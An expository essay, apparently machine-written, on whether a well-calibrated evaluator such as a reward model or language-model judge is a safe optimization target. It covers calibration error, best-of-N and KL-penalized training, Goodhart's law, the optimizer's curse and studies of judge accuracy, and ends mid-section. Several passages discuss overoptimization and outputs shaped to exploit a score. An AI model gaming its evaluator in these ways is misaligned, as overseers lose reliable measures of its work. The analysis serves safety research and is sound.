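# Is a well-calibrated evaluator enough to make a safe optimization target?

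## What calibration measures and what an optimizer does

Developers of language models need to know how good an output is far more often than they can pay a person to check, so they use a program to score outputs. The program may be a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), a second language model acting as judge, or a suite of tests that runs a piece of code. All of these are evaluators, a term for anything that scores outputs in place of the true standard. Developers then use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs, or to train the model that produces them. Either way, the score becomes a target, and high-scoring outputs become more common whether or not their scores are accurate.

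Suppose a software company's chatbot answers customers' questions about its product. A language-model judge reads each answer and gives it a score, S, from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The true value, V, is 1 if an expert with the documentation would find the answer correct, and 0 otherwise. (In other settings, V might be a grade from 1 to 5 or any other measure of quality.) The company sees S for every answer, but V only for the few answers it sends to an expert.

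The judge is calibrated if, among answers that receive score s, the average true value is s:

E[V | S = s] = s, for every score s.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that if a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) extends the idea to outcomes on any numerical scale, where a forecast is calibrated if a user can take it at face value.

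The average in that equation is taken over a particular set of outputs, here the answers the chatbot normally gives to the questions customers normally ask. In general, ordinary outputs are those from the source on which the developer calibrated the evaluator, before any optimization against it. If the source changes, the equation can fail even if the judge stays the same. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore ask that when a judge serves as a training reward, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 should be correct, and that this should stay true as the model changes during training. They add that earlier work had measured judges' calibration only on fixed benchmarks, if at all.

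### Measuring calibration

In this invented example, experts check 1,000 of the chatbot's answers. The company groups the answers by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Score band | Answers | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
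| 0.4–0.6 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 330 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.007 |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the third. A calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here it is 0.022, the sum of the last column. That is good by the standards of real judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured 0.074 for their own judge during training, and 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model.

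The top band is still badly calibrated. Its answers score 0.90 on average but only 55% of them are correct. The band adds just 0.007 to the total because it holds only 2% of the answers. For uses where the worst case matters, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band. Here it is 0.35, though with only 20 answers in the band the true gap could easily be 0.2 or 0.5. Guo and colleagues also warn that a reliability diagram does not show how many samples each point represents.

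The choice of bands can also hide a problem. If the company merged the top two bands, ECE would stay at 0.022, but the largest gap in the table would shrink to 0.03 and nothing would suggest a problem among the highest scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists sensitivity to binning among the main limitations of ECE and notes that papers rarely justify the binning they use.

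Much of the literature on language models uses "calibration" differently, to mean whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often it is right. A chatbot that tells a customer it is 90% sure may be badly calibrated in this sense even when the judge's scores are fine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three places to look for this kind of calibration: the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Training on human feedback tends to make it worse, and none of the nine recent model reports they checked gives a figure for it. The two kinds of calibration also have different remedies. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an extra reward term that penalizes the distance between a model's confidence and the correctness of its answer, which would change the trained model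 but not the evaluator. An absolute distance looks like the wrong penalty, because a model that is right 70% of the time would do best under it by expressing complete certainty. A squared distance avoids this. The two kinds of calibration are hardest to keep apart when one network is both the trained model and the evaluator. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that this is the case for DeepSeek-V4, which serves as its own reward model during training.

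### Calibration and discrimination

If the company replaced its judge with a program that scored every answer 0.458, the overall share of correct answers in the table, the program would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because its score would match the share of answers that are correct. But it would be useless for choosing between two answers, since both would get the same score.

The judge lacks discrimination, the ability to give better outputs different scores from worse ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect poor calibration. Dividing all of the judge's scores by ten would ruin their calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

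Recalibration usually makes an evaluator's scores more accurate without changing how it ranks items. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) fitted 17 calibration methods to the 1-to-5 ratings of several language-model judges, on five datasets with human ratings. Their top-ranked method cut the typical error against the human ratings by about 31%. Across all methods, the median rank correlation between judge and human was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Most of the standard methods apply a non-decreasing function to the scores, so they cannot put a lower-scoring item above a higher-scoring one.

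Mean squared error contains both properties. Write R = E[V | S] for the recalibrated score, meaning the average true value of outputs with that score, and v for the average true value overall. Then

E[(S − V)²] = E[(S − R)²] − E[(R − v)²] + Var(V).

Gneiting and Resin call the three terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The formula comes from writing S − V as (S − R) + (R − V). R − V averages to zero at any given score, so the cross term vanishes and the error is E[(S − R)²] + E[(R − V)²]. The second term is the variance of V that the score leaves unexplained, which equals Var(V) − E[(R − v)²]. Discrimination, E[(R − v)²], is subtracted because it reduces the error.

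Applied to the chatbot, treating every answer as if it had its band's mean score, the formula gives:

| Scorer | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.248 | 0.202 |
| 0.458 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| The judge's scores divided by ten | 0.412 | 0.210 | 0.049 | 0.248 | 0.409 |

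The constant scorer has the lowest ECE, and the judge has the lowest squared error. The divided scores are worst on both measures, but they work exactly as well as the judge's scores for picking the higher-scoring of two answers. The value of calibration therefore depends on how the optimizer uses the scores.

### Two optimizers

A policy is the model that produces outputs, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Best-of-N draws N outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a minimal example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The worse output is kept only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N, or less than one in a thousand at N = 10. Only the order of the scores matters.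 Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models' scores after their experiments and noted that this had no effect on best-of-N.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, over many rounds, by making high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers commonly restrain it with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy π moves away from its starting point π₀. The training objective is then

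(average score under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from the new policy. The objective has an exact optimum, in which each output's new probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(S(y)/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives a short proof that this optimum is unique, and points out that physicists have long used the same formula under the name of the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Actual training runs only approximate it.

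The density ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the quantity inside the logarithm, is how many times more likely an output is after optimization than before. For best-of-N it cannot exceed N. If no single output is very probable, the ratio is close to N × F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the policy's outputs that score no higher than y. At N = 16, an output at the top becomes about 16 times more likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the ratio also depends on the size of score differences. With β = 0.05, the ratio for an answer that scores 0.9 is about 55 times the ratio for an answer to the same question that scores 0.7.

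KL is also the usual measure of how much optimization has occurred. For best-of-N, it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Many papers treated that formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their two-output example, the true KL never exceeds log 2, however large N is. Researchers at OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats (units of KL) before true value began to fall. Best-of-N would need an N of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

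Selected outputs are those that reach the user or the training step because the evaluator scored them highly. In the chatbot example, the judge is wrong by 0.35 in the top band. If every question draws on the same mix of answers as the first table, best-of-16 raises that band's share from 2% of all answers to about 28% of selected answers, a density ratio of nearly 14.

### Four ways a target can fail

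Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four forms, which for an evaluator come to this:

- Regressional: selecting for high scores also selects for the errors that made them high.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual outputs, where the old relation between score and value no longer holds.
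- Causal: the optimizer changes something that went along with quality without producing it, so the score moves and the value does not.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own shapes outputs to exploit the score.

Calibration bears most directly on the regressional form. Suppose a raw score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. A calibrated evaluator already corrects for this and scores the answer 1 point above average. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true value would keep rising with the score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form.

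Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while true value stalls or falls. *Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of true value. More calibration data from the starting model may not help. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) illustrates this with a judge that overrates outputs that are rare under the starting model. Recalibrating the judge on that model's samples misses the error, and later training concentrates on those outputs.

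### Two standards for a safe target

"Safe" could mean at least two things. The predictive standard requires that the score still predict the true value of selected outputs, so that answers selected with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. The no-harm standard requires only that harder optimization never reduce average true value below its starting level.

The chatbot's judge shows how much the two standards can differ. Under the same assumption about the mix of answers, the company starts with 45.8% of its answers correct. Best-of-8 raises that to about 67%, with an average score of 0.72. At best-of-16, the average score rises to 0.76 but the share correct slips to about 66%. As N grows further, nearly every delivered answer comes from the top band, so the average score approaches 0.90 and the share correct falls towards 55%. The judge fails the predictive standard by a wide margin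 but meets the no-harm standard at every N, although the company would have been much better off stopping at 8. If 30% of the top band were correct instead of 55%, the judge would also fail the no-harm standard at large N.

An evaluator that meets the predictive standard also meets the no-harm standard as long as the optimizer raises the average score. Average score equals average true value both before and after optimization, so both rise by the same amount. Small errors do limited damage. If the two averages differ by at most 0.02 both before and after optimization, average true value can fall by at most 0.04. The constant scorer meets both standards because choosing by its scores is choosing at random, so a safe target can still be useless. Both standards also take V as given. If the expert's verdict is a poor guide to what customers need, the company can end up with a worse chatbot even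 when the evaluator meets either standard.

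## When calibration survives optimization

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for managers who rank investments by estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero, the chosen investment will on average be worth less than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 above the true value. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, a figure Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

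The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is at most as high. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is best, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which sets out this argument, adds that the average is exactly zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to the best option.

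The curse is also more persistent than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54. The overestimate is this large even though the highest estimate picks the best option 73% of the time.

Being unbiased is different from being calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if, for an option with a given true value, the estimates average to that value. An evaluator is calibrated if, among outputs with a given score, the true values average to that score. Someone choosing between outputs knows the scores but not the true values, so calibration is the property that matters for the choice.

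### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with a posterior expectation: the average true value, given the estimate and a prior distribution of true values. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the formula is

expected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The fraction is the shrinkage factor. It pulls estimates towards the mean, and it pulls noisy ones harder.

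Suppose a chatbot's answers to one question have an average quality of 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A judge scores these answers, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for short answers and 20 for long ones.

| Answer | Error | Raw score | Shrinkage factor | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer A | 5 | 70 | 0.8 | 68.0 |
| Long answer B | 20 | 85 | 0.2 | 65.0 |
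| Short answer C | 5 | 64 | 0.8 | 63.2 |

If the company chose by raw score, it would deliver B, expecting 85 points but getting 65 on average. Choosing by expected quality would lead it to deliver A, which would average the 68 points it expected. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the same idea to experiments, using a model that can shrink each experiment's estimated effect by a different amount.

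If every answer had the same error, shrinkage would change the estimates of quality but not which answer is chosen. With an error of 10 points throughout, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would have an average raw score of about 85 and an average quality of about 72.5. Its shrunken score would also average about 72.5.

Sometimes the right correction reverses the order of the highest scores. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at AI Safety Camp, simulated actions whose errors were normally distributed, but with a standard deviation drawn at random for each action. Extremely high estimates were therefore mostly due to large errors. The expected true value rose with the estimate at first, but for very high estimates it fell back towards the overall average, so a calibrated evaluator would give those actions middling scores.

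With a correct prior, the same problem does not return when we choose among adjusted estimates. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay objected that it should, because adjusted estimates are just a new batch of estimates. But each posterior expectation is already the average true value of its option given all the raw estimates. Picking the highest adds no information, so the average surprise is zero. The same reasoning shows that no other way of choosing from those estimates does better on average.

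The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. If the company in the last example believed that quality varied by 20 points when it really varied by 10, it would use a shrinkage factor of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. It would then expect 80 points from the best of 16 answers and get 72.5. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people who don't know the prior tend to err in this direction, by choosing one that is too wide. The post also describes a method that needs no prior, which is to choose with one unbiased estimate and predict the result with another whose errors are independent. This gives an unbiased forecast for the chosen option, though it doesn't improve the choice.

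### The general result

Nothing in the argument depends on normal distributions. Take a single prompt, and suppose that E[V | S = s] = s holds exactly for the starting policy's outputs to that prompt, at every score. Now let an optimizer multiply the probability of each output y by a weight w that depends only on its score:

π(y) = π₀(y) × w(S(y)).

The weights are never negative, and they average to 1 under π₀ so that the new probabilities still sum to 1.

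All outputs that score 0.7 have their probabilities multiplied by the same number. They may be much more common after optimization, but the mix of good and bad among them is the same as before, so their average true value is still 0.7. The same holds at every other score, so the evaluator stays calibrated.

It follows that average true value equals average score under the new policy:

E_π[V] = E₀[w(S) × V] = E₀[w(S) × S] = E_π[S].

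The middle step averages within each score, where w is constant and V averages to s. Subtracting the starting average gives the gain in true value:

E_π[V] − E₀[V] = E₀[w(S) × S] − E₀[S] = Cov₀(w(S), S).

This covariance cannot be negative if higher scores never get lower weights. For any two ordinary outputs with scores s and s′, the product (w(s) − w(s′)) × (s − s′) is never negative, because both factors have the same sign or at least one is zero. The average of this product over many randomly drawn pairs is twice the covariance. An evaluator that satisfies the assumptions therefore meets both the predictive standard and the no-harm standard, however strong the optimization is.

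Best-of-N qualifies. Let F(s) be the share of ordinary outputs that score s or less, and F⁻(s) the share that score strictly less. The winner has score s with probability F(s)^N − F⁻(s)^N. If ties go to a random one of the tied outputs, a winner with score s is just a random ordinary output with that score. The weight is

w(s) = [F(s)^N − F⁻(s)^N] / [F(s) − F⁻(s)],

which never decreases as s rises.

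The ideal solution to the KL-penalized problem also qualifies, because its weight, exp(s/β) divided by a constant, increases with the score s. A filter that discards every output below some score qualifies too, since its weight is zero below the threshold and constant above it.

For example, suppose that a chatbot's answers to one question receive only three scores, and that the judge is exactly calibrated on them.

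| Score | Share correct | Before optimization | Best-of-4 | KL-penalized, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 34.7% | 22.9% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 59.0% | 68.5% |
| Average score = share correct | | 41% | 65.8% | 68.0% |

More optimization would raise the share correct towards 80% but never past it. In best-of-N, this happens because an extra draw can raise the highest score but never lower it. For the KL-penalized solution, the average score rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the score under the current policy. True value rises at the same rate, and stops rising only when every output has the highest available score.

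The no-harm standard requires less than calibration. Replacing S with R = E[V | S] in the covariance shows that true value cannot fall as long as R never decreases as the score rises. A judge whose scores are all ten times too low would still meet the standard. So if true value falls as N grows in best-of-N, a higher score must go with a lower average value on at least some prompts. In the earlier example, the top band of the chatbot's judge had a lower average value than the band below it.

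### What the result requires

The derivation uses four conditions, and all of them are demanding.

Calibration must hold within each prompt. A company that pools its checks over all questions might find that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are correct, even though the figure is 90% for installation questions and 50% for billing questions. Best-of-N compares answers to the same question, so the pooled figure doesn't support the derivation. If calibration holds within every prompt, it also holds when customers start asking a different mix of questions.

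Calibration must be exact even at rare scores, because selection can make a rare error common, as the chatbot's top band showed. For a fixed question, each answer is either correct or not. If the judge gave every distinct answer its own score, exact calibration would therefore require each score to be 0 or 1, and the judge would have to be perfect. An imperfect judge can be exactly calibrated only if correct and incorrect answers share scores. That is one reason to round scores into bands before optimizing as well as before measuring calibration. If the company checks calibration by band but selects on unrounded scores, the optimizer can still exploit differences inside a band.

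For calibration to survive, the optimizer must reweight answers by score alone. Suppose half of the answers scored 0.8 cite the documentation and are 90% correct, while the other half cite nothing and are 70% correct. If training leaves three uncited answers for every cited one at that score, the share correct falls from 80% to 75%, although the judge hasn't changed. A tie-breaking rule that favoured uncited answers could have the same effect. The ideal KL-penalized solution avoids this, but a real training run adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, and nothing ensures that the probabilities of equally scored outputs change by the same factor.

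Finally, every output must come from the calibrated source. The optimizer in the derivation only reweights the starting policy's outputs, so it never produces anything that policy could not. The result does not cover answers from a different model or text that someone has written to fool the judge.

### Does Bayesian uncertainty beat Goodhart's law?

Before language-model judges were common, AI safety researchers argued about whether an AI system could safely maximize an uncertain estimate of what people value, provided it represented the uncertainty properly. In this closely related question, the expected value under that uncertainty plays the role of a calibrated score.

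Stuart Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) argued that calibration can survive optimization. In its example, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising variables that people might care about. It knows five that matter, and knows that 100 of another 1,000 matter, but not which. If its target includes only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and ignores everything else, a typical Goodhart failure. Armstrong instead defined the target as the lowest value among all 105 variables that matter, and had the agent maximize the expected value of that target. Some of the unknown variables took 40 times as much of the budget to raise as the others. When there were only a few of these, the agent mostly gambled that none of them mattered. When there were 40, at least one almost certainly did, so the agent had to raise them all. It became cautious through ordinary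 maximization, because its target included what the designers knew about their own ignorance. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong concluded more generally that if designers account for all their uncertainty well enough, no Goodhart problem remains.

Abram Demski (2019) replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of imperfect targets is itself an imperfect target. It may withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to expect a qualitative difference.

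Demski accepted that calibrated learning, in which a system corrects estimates that prove systematically too high or too low, helps a lot with regressional errors. In the discussion under the post, Demski imagined a system in which the options estimated above 0.99 turn out to have an average true value of 0.5. A calibrated learner would mark them down, and the new top choices would have estimates of about 0.989. But it can do this only after seeing enough such cases, so extreme values it has rarely seen remain a danger, and hard optimization tends to find them.

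The reply also questioned whether Bayesian reasoning delivers calibration. The usual guarantees assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses in the prior is true. Without that assumption, a Bayesian system can repeatedly overestimate and fail to correct itself. Even a true hypothesis may have little influence. Suppose a system gives equal probability to two theories, that people want paperclips and that they want staples. It has no reason to make half of each, and may make only staples if they are cheaper to produce. Armstrong answered that the losses would be limited if the target fell steeply whenever something important was missing, as it does in the example with the 105 variables. Demski agreed that some further assumption of this kind was needed, but was unsure about Armstrong's.

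The *AISC team report* supports each of them on a different point. With ideal beliefs, the expected value stays unbiased even at the action that maximizes it, so the optimizer's curse does not occur. With misspecified beliefs, the agent is maximizing a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to the beliefs themselves. The team doubted that adding beliefs about the beliefs would help. Armstrong later conceded part of this, writing in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that the problem will always remain if the target omits a key variable. Armstrong still defended Bayesian mixtures where the variables are known, arguing that any good argument for a more cautious rule, such as maximizing the worst case, is information that the mixture could include.

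Another commenter on Demski's post argued that a calibrated system would avoid disasters in unfamiliar extremes because it would recognize an unusual case, become much less certain about it, and ask its overseer before acting. Demski replied that this describes a different property, "knows-what-it-knows" learning, in which a system makes no claim when it has too little evidence. Also, at some point further questions are no longer worth asking, and the system maximizes whatever uncertain target is left. Demski expected the best-looking options to be unfamiliar ones, because there are more of them and the hypotheses disagree more about them. Some would look excellent on balance but be terrible under one plausible hypothesis. This risk was part of the appeal of quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the top one.

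Demski's distinction seems right for evaluators too. The program that scores every answer 0.458 is perfectly calibrated on ordinary outputs but can never flag an unfamiliar one. An evaluator could be calibrated and also recognize unfamiliar inputs, but a reliability diagram is evidence only of calibration. Whether real evaluators recognize unfamiliar inputs needs a separate test.

Armstrong's conditional claim is correct, and the reweighting result is a version of it that needs no prior, because calibration is a fact about frequencies. Experts can check those frequencies by sampling, but only where they have samples. Demski's worry about extremes is therefore that two of the four conditions may fail: calibration may not be exact at rare scores, and some outputs may come from outside the calibrated source.

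### Averages and individual failures

Even when all four conditions hold, outputs still fail at the rate the calibrated score implies. Of a million outputs with a score of 0.999, about a thousand will be failures. The optimizer cannot remove them, because they have the same score as the 999,000 good ones. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps in a task, each with an independent 0.999 chance of being right, it has only a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake.

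The average also doesn't determine whether failures occur separately or all together. If the million outputs are separate answers to different customers, the number of failures will probably be close to 1,000. If they are a million copies of one software update that the evaluator scored 0.999, either all work or all fail, though the expected number of failures is still 1,000.

Rates this low are also hard to verify. If experts check 1,000 outputs with a score of 0.999 and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, three times the rate the score implies.

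How much a given rate matters depends on what V measures. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1 to the company and each wrong one costs it $5,000. Answers with a 0.999 chance of being correct then lose about $4 each on average. The judge may be perfectly calibrated for correctness, but correctness is the wrong quantity to optimize here. A score calibrated to net dollar value would put those answers at about −4, below giving no answer.

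## Calibration across prompts and choice within one prompt

The reweighting result requires an evaluator calibrated within each prompt. A reliability diagram usually pools answers to many prompts, so it can show perfect calibration even when the evaluator gives the worse answer the higher score on every prompt.

### A calibrated judge that picks worse answers

Suppose half of the chatbot's questions are about installation and half are about billing. In this invented example the judge uses only two scores.

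| Question type | Score | Share of that type's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.6 | 90% | 65% |
| Installation | 0.4 | 10% | 85% |
| Billing | 0.6 | 10% | 15% |
| Billing | 0.4 | 90% | 35% |

Nine in ten of the answers that score 0.6 are about installation, so 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 15% = 60% of all answers with that score are correct. Of the answers that score 0.4, one in ten is about installation, so 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40% are correct. The judge is therefore exactly calibrated over all questions, with an ECE of zero. But within each type of question, an answer that scores 0.4 is more likely to be correct than one that scores 0.6.

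This could happen if the judge gave higher scores to answers without caveats. Perhaps the chatbot rarely hedges about installation, where it is usually right, and often hedges about billing, where it is usually wrong. A lack of caveats then indicates an easy question, even though, for any given question, the hedged answers are better. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Best-of-N compares answers to the same question, so it picks the worse kind whenever it has both. If every question of a type has the same mix of answers, the results are:

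| Selection method | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 0.50 | 50% |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.58 | 42% |
| Best-of-N, very large N | 0.60 | 40% |

The share of correct answers falls by exactly as much as the average score rises. The judge fails both the predictive standard and the no-harm standard whenever N is greater than 1, and a KL penalty only limits the harm.

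Selection has changed the mix of answers at each score. A score of 0.6 is normal for an installation answer but unusually high for a billing answer. Best-of-4 therefore makes billing answers with that score about 3.4 times as common as before, but installation answers only 1.1 times as common. Billing's share of the answers that score 0.6 rises from 10% to 26%, and only 52% of the answers with that score are now correct.

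The same thing can be seen in the covariance between score and true value. If an evaluator is calibrated, E[S × V] = E[S²], so Cov(S, V) must equal Var(S). That covariance has two parts:

Cov(S, V) = covariance between the prompts' average scores and average values + average covariance within a prompt.

In the example, this is 0.0100 = 0.0136 − 0.0036. Pooled calibration constrains only the total, so a strong positive relation between prompts can hide a negative one within them. Selection depends only on score differences within a prompt. Adding 0.3 to every score for one prompt would not change the best-of-N choice. It would not change the KL-penalized optimum either, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1.

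Pooled measures of discrimination don't reveal the problem either. The judge's AUROC is 0.60 over all questions but 0.46 within each type, slightly worse than chance.

If the company noticed the pattern, it could recalibrate the judge separately for each type. Installation answers that now score 0.4 would then score 0.85, above the 0.65 given to the others, and the order of billing answers would reverse too. Best-of-4 would then give 53% correct answers, and a very large N would give 60%. This works only because the company knows which grouping matters. Calibration on many groups at once is a stronger property, and there are separate methods for achieving it.

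### How well real scores separate answers to one question

A less extreme failure is a score that doesn't help distinguish better from worse answers to the same prompt. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that gets 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right. If every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

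They then compared four ways of getting a model to score its own answers, using nine models and four reasoning benchmarks. The scores served as weights in a vote among several sampled answers. The last column shows how many fewer samples a ten-sample weighted vote used than an ordinary majority vote needed to reach the same accuracy.

| How the model scores its answer | Calibration error | Correct answer scores higher, same question | Samples saved |
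|---|---|---|---|
| States 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| States a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of generating the answer | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Choosing the method with the lowest calibration error would have meant choosing the least useful of the four. Four methods are too few to establish a general relationship between calibration and usefulness.

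Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar gap for scores based on how strongly a model favours its most likely next words. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions. With their best-performing score, a correct answer outscored an incorrect answer to a different question 80.1% of the time, but an incorrect answer to the same question only 58.3% of the time. Across all pairs the figure was 79.9%, because about 99% of them came from different questions. For one model, another of their scores did slightly worse than chance within questions (0.47) but better than chance between them (0.61), as in the invented example.

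A company therefore cannot learn how well its judge selects by having experts check one answer to each of 1,000 questions, because that sample contains no two answers to the same question. Checking four answers to each of 250 questions would cost about the same and give 1,500 same-question pairs.

### A direct test of best-of-4

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the gain from selecting among answers in practice. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models and compare them. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and best-of-4 selection kept the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

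Landesberg compared these scores with a reference score for each answer. The overall correlation was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced it to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had good answers.

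The judge recovered 21.0% of the gain over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

A simple model predicts roughly this result. It assumes that within each prompt, scores and true values are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and that there are no ties. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected true value ρ standard deviations above average. On average, the highest of N scores is as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest of N true values, so picking the top-scoring answer recovers a fraction ρ of the possible gain. With ρ = 0.27, that would be 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall largely to ties.

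When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt's set of answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart. Including obviously bad answers in a benchmark can make a judge look far more useful than it will be in deployment.

Five judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, showed the same gap to different degrees.

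| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five judges did better than chance, so on average selection missed much of the possible gain but did no harm. A judge could still have ranked responses backwards on some prompts. The judges are also older models, and the strongest did much better than the rest.

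The reference scores are the main weakness of the study. Landesberg took them as given from an earlier dataset. The prompts and models match those in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 produced the reference scores by scoring each answer once, with some randomness in its output. The scores are not human judgments, and they come from the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg names as the judge in the main test. The 21.0% figure therefore describes how well one set of model scores predicts another.

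Noise in the reference scores probably makes the judge look worse than it is. Part of the lead of the answer with the highest reference score is due to luck, as in the optimizer's curse, and no judge could recover that part of the gain. Oddly, GPT-5.2's scores match the reference scores much better than GPT-5's own scores do, so the description of the judge or the labels may be incomplete.

Landesberg also found a gap on 512 mathematics problems with objectively right or wrong answers, so it does not depend entirely on those labels. The correlation there was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and the judge recovered 30% of the possible gain. The main test mixes answers from several models, while best-of-N normally draws all its answers from one. In a trial of that usual setup, the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain, but the trial had just 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores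 as the reference.

### Ties and pairwise judging

In the main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. For about 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice among them was random.

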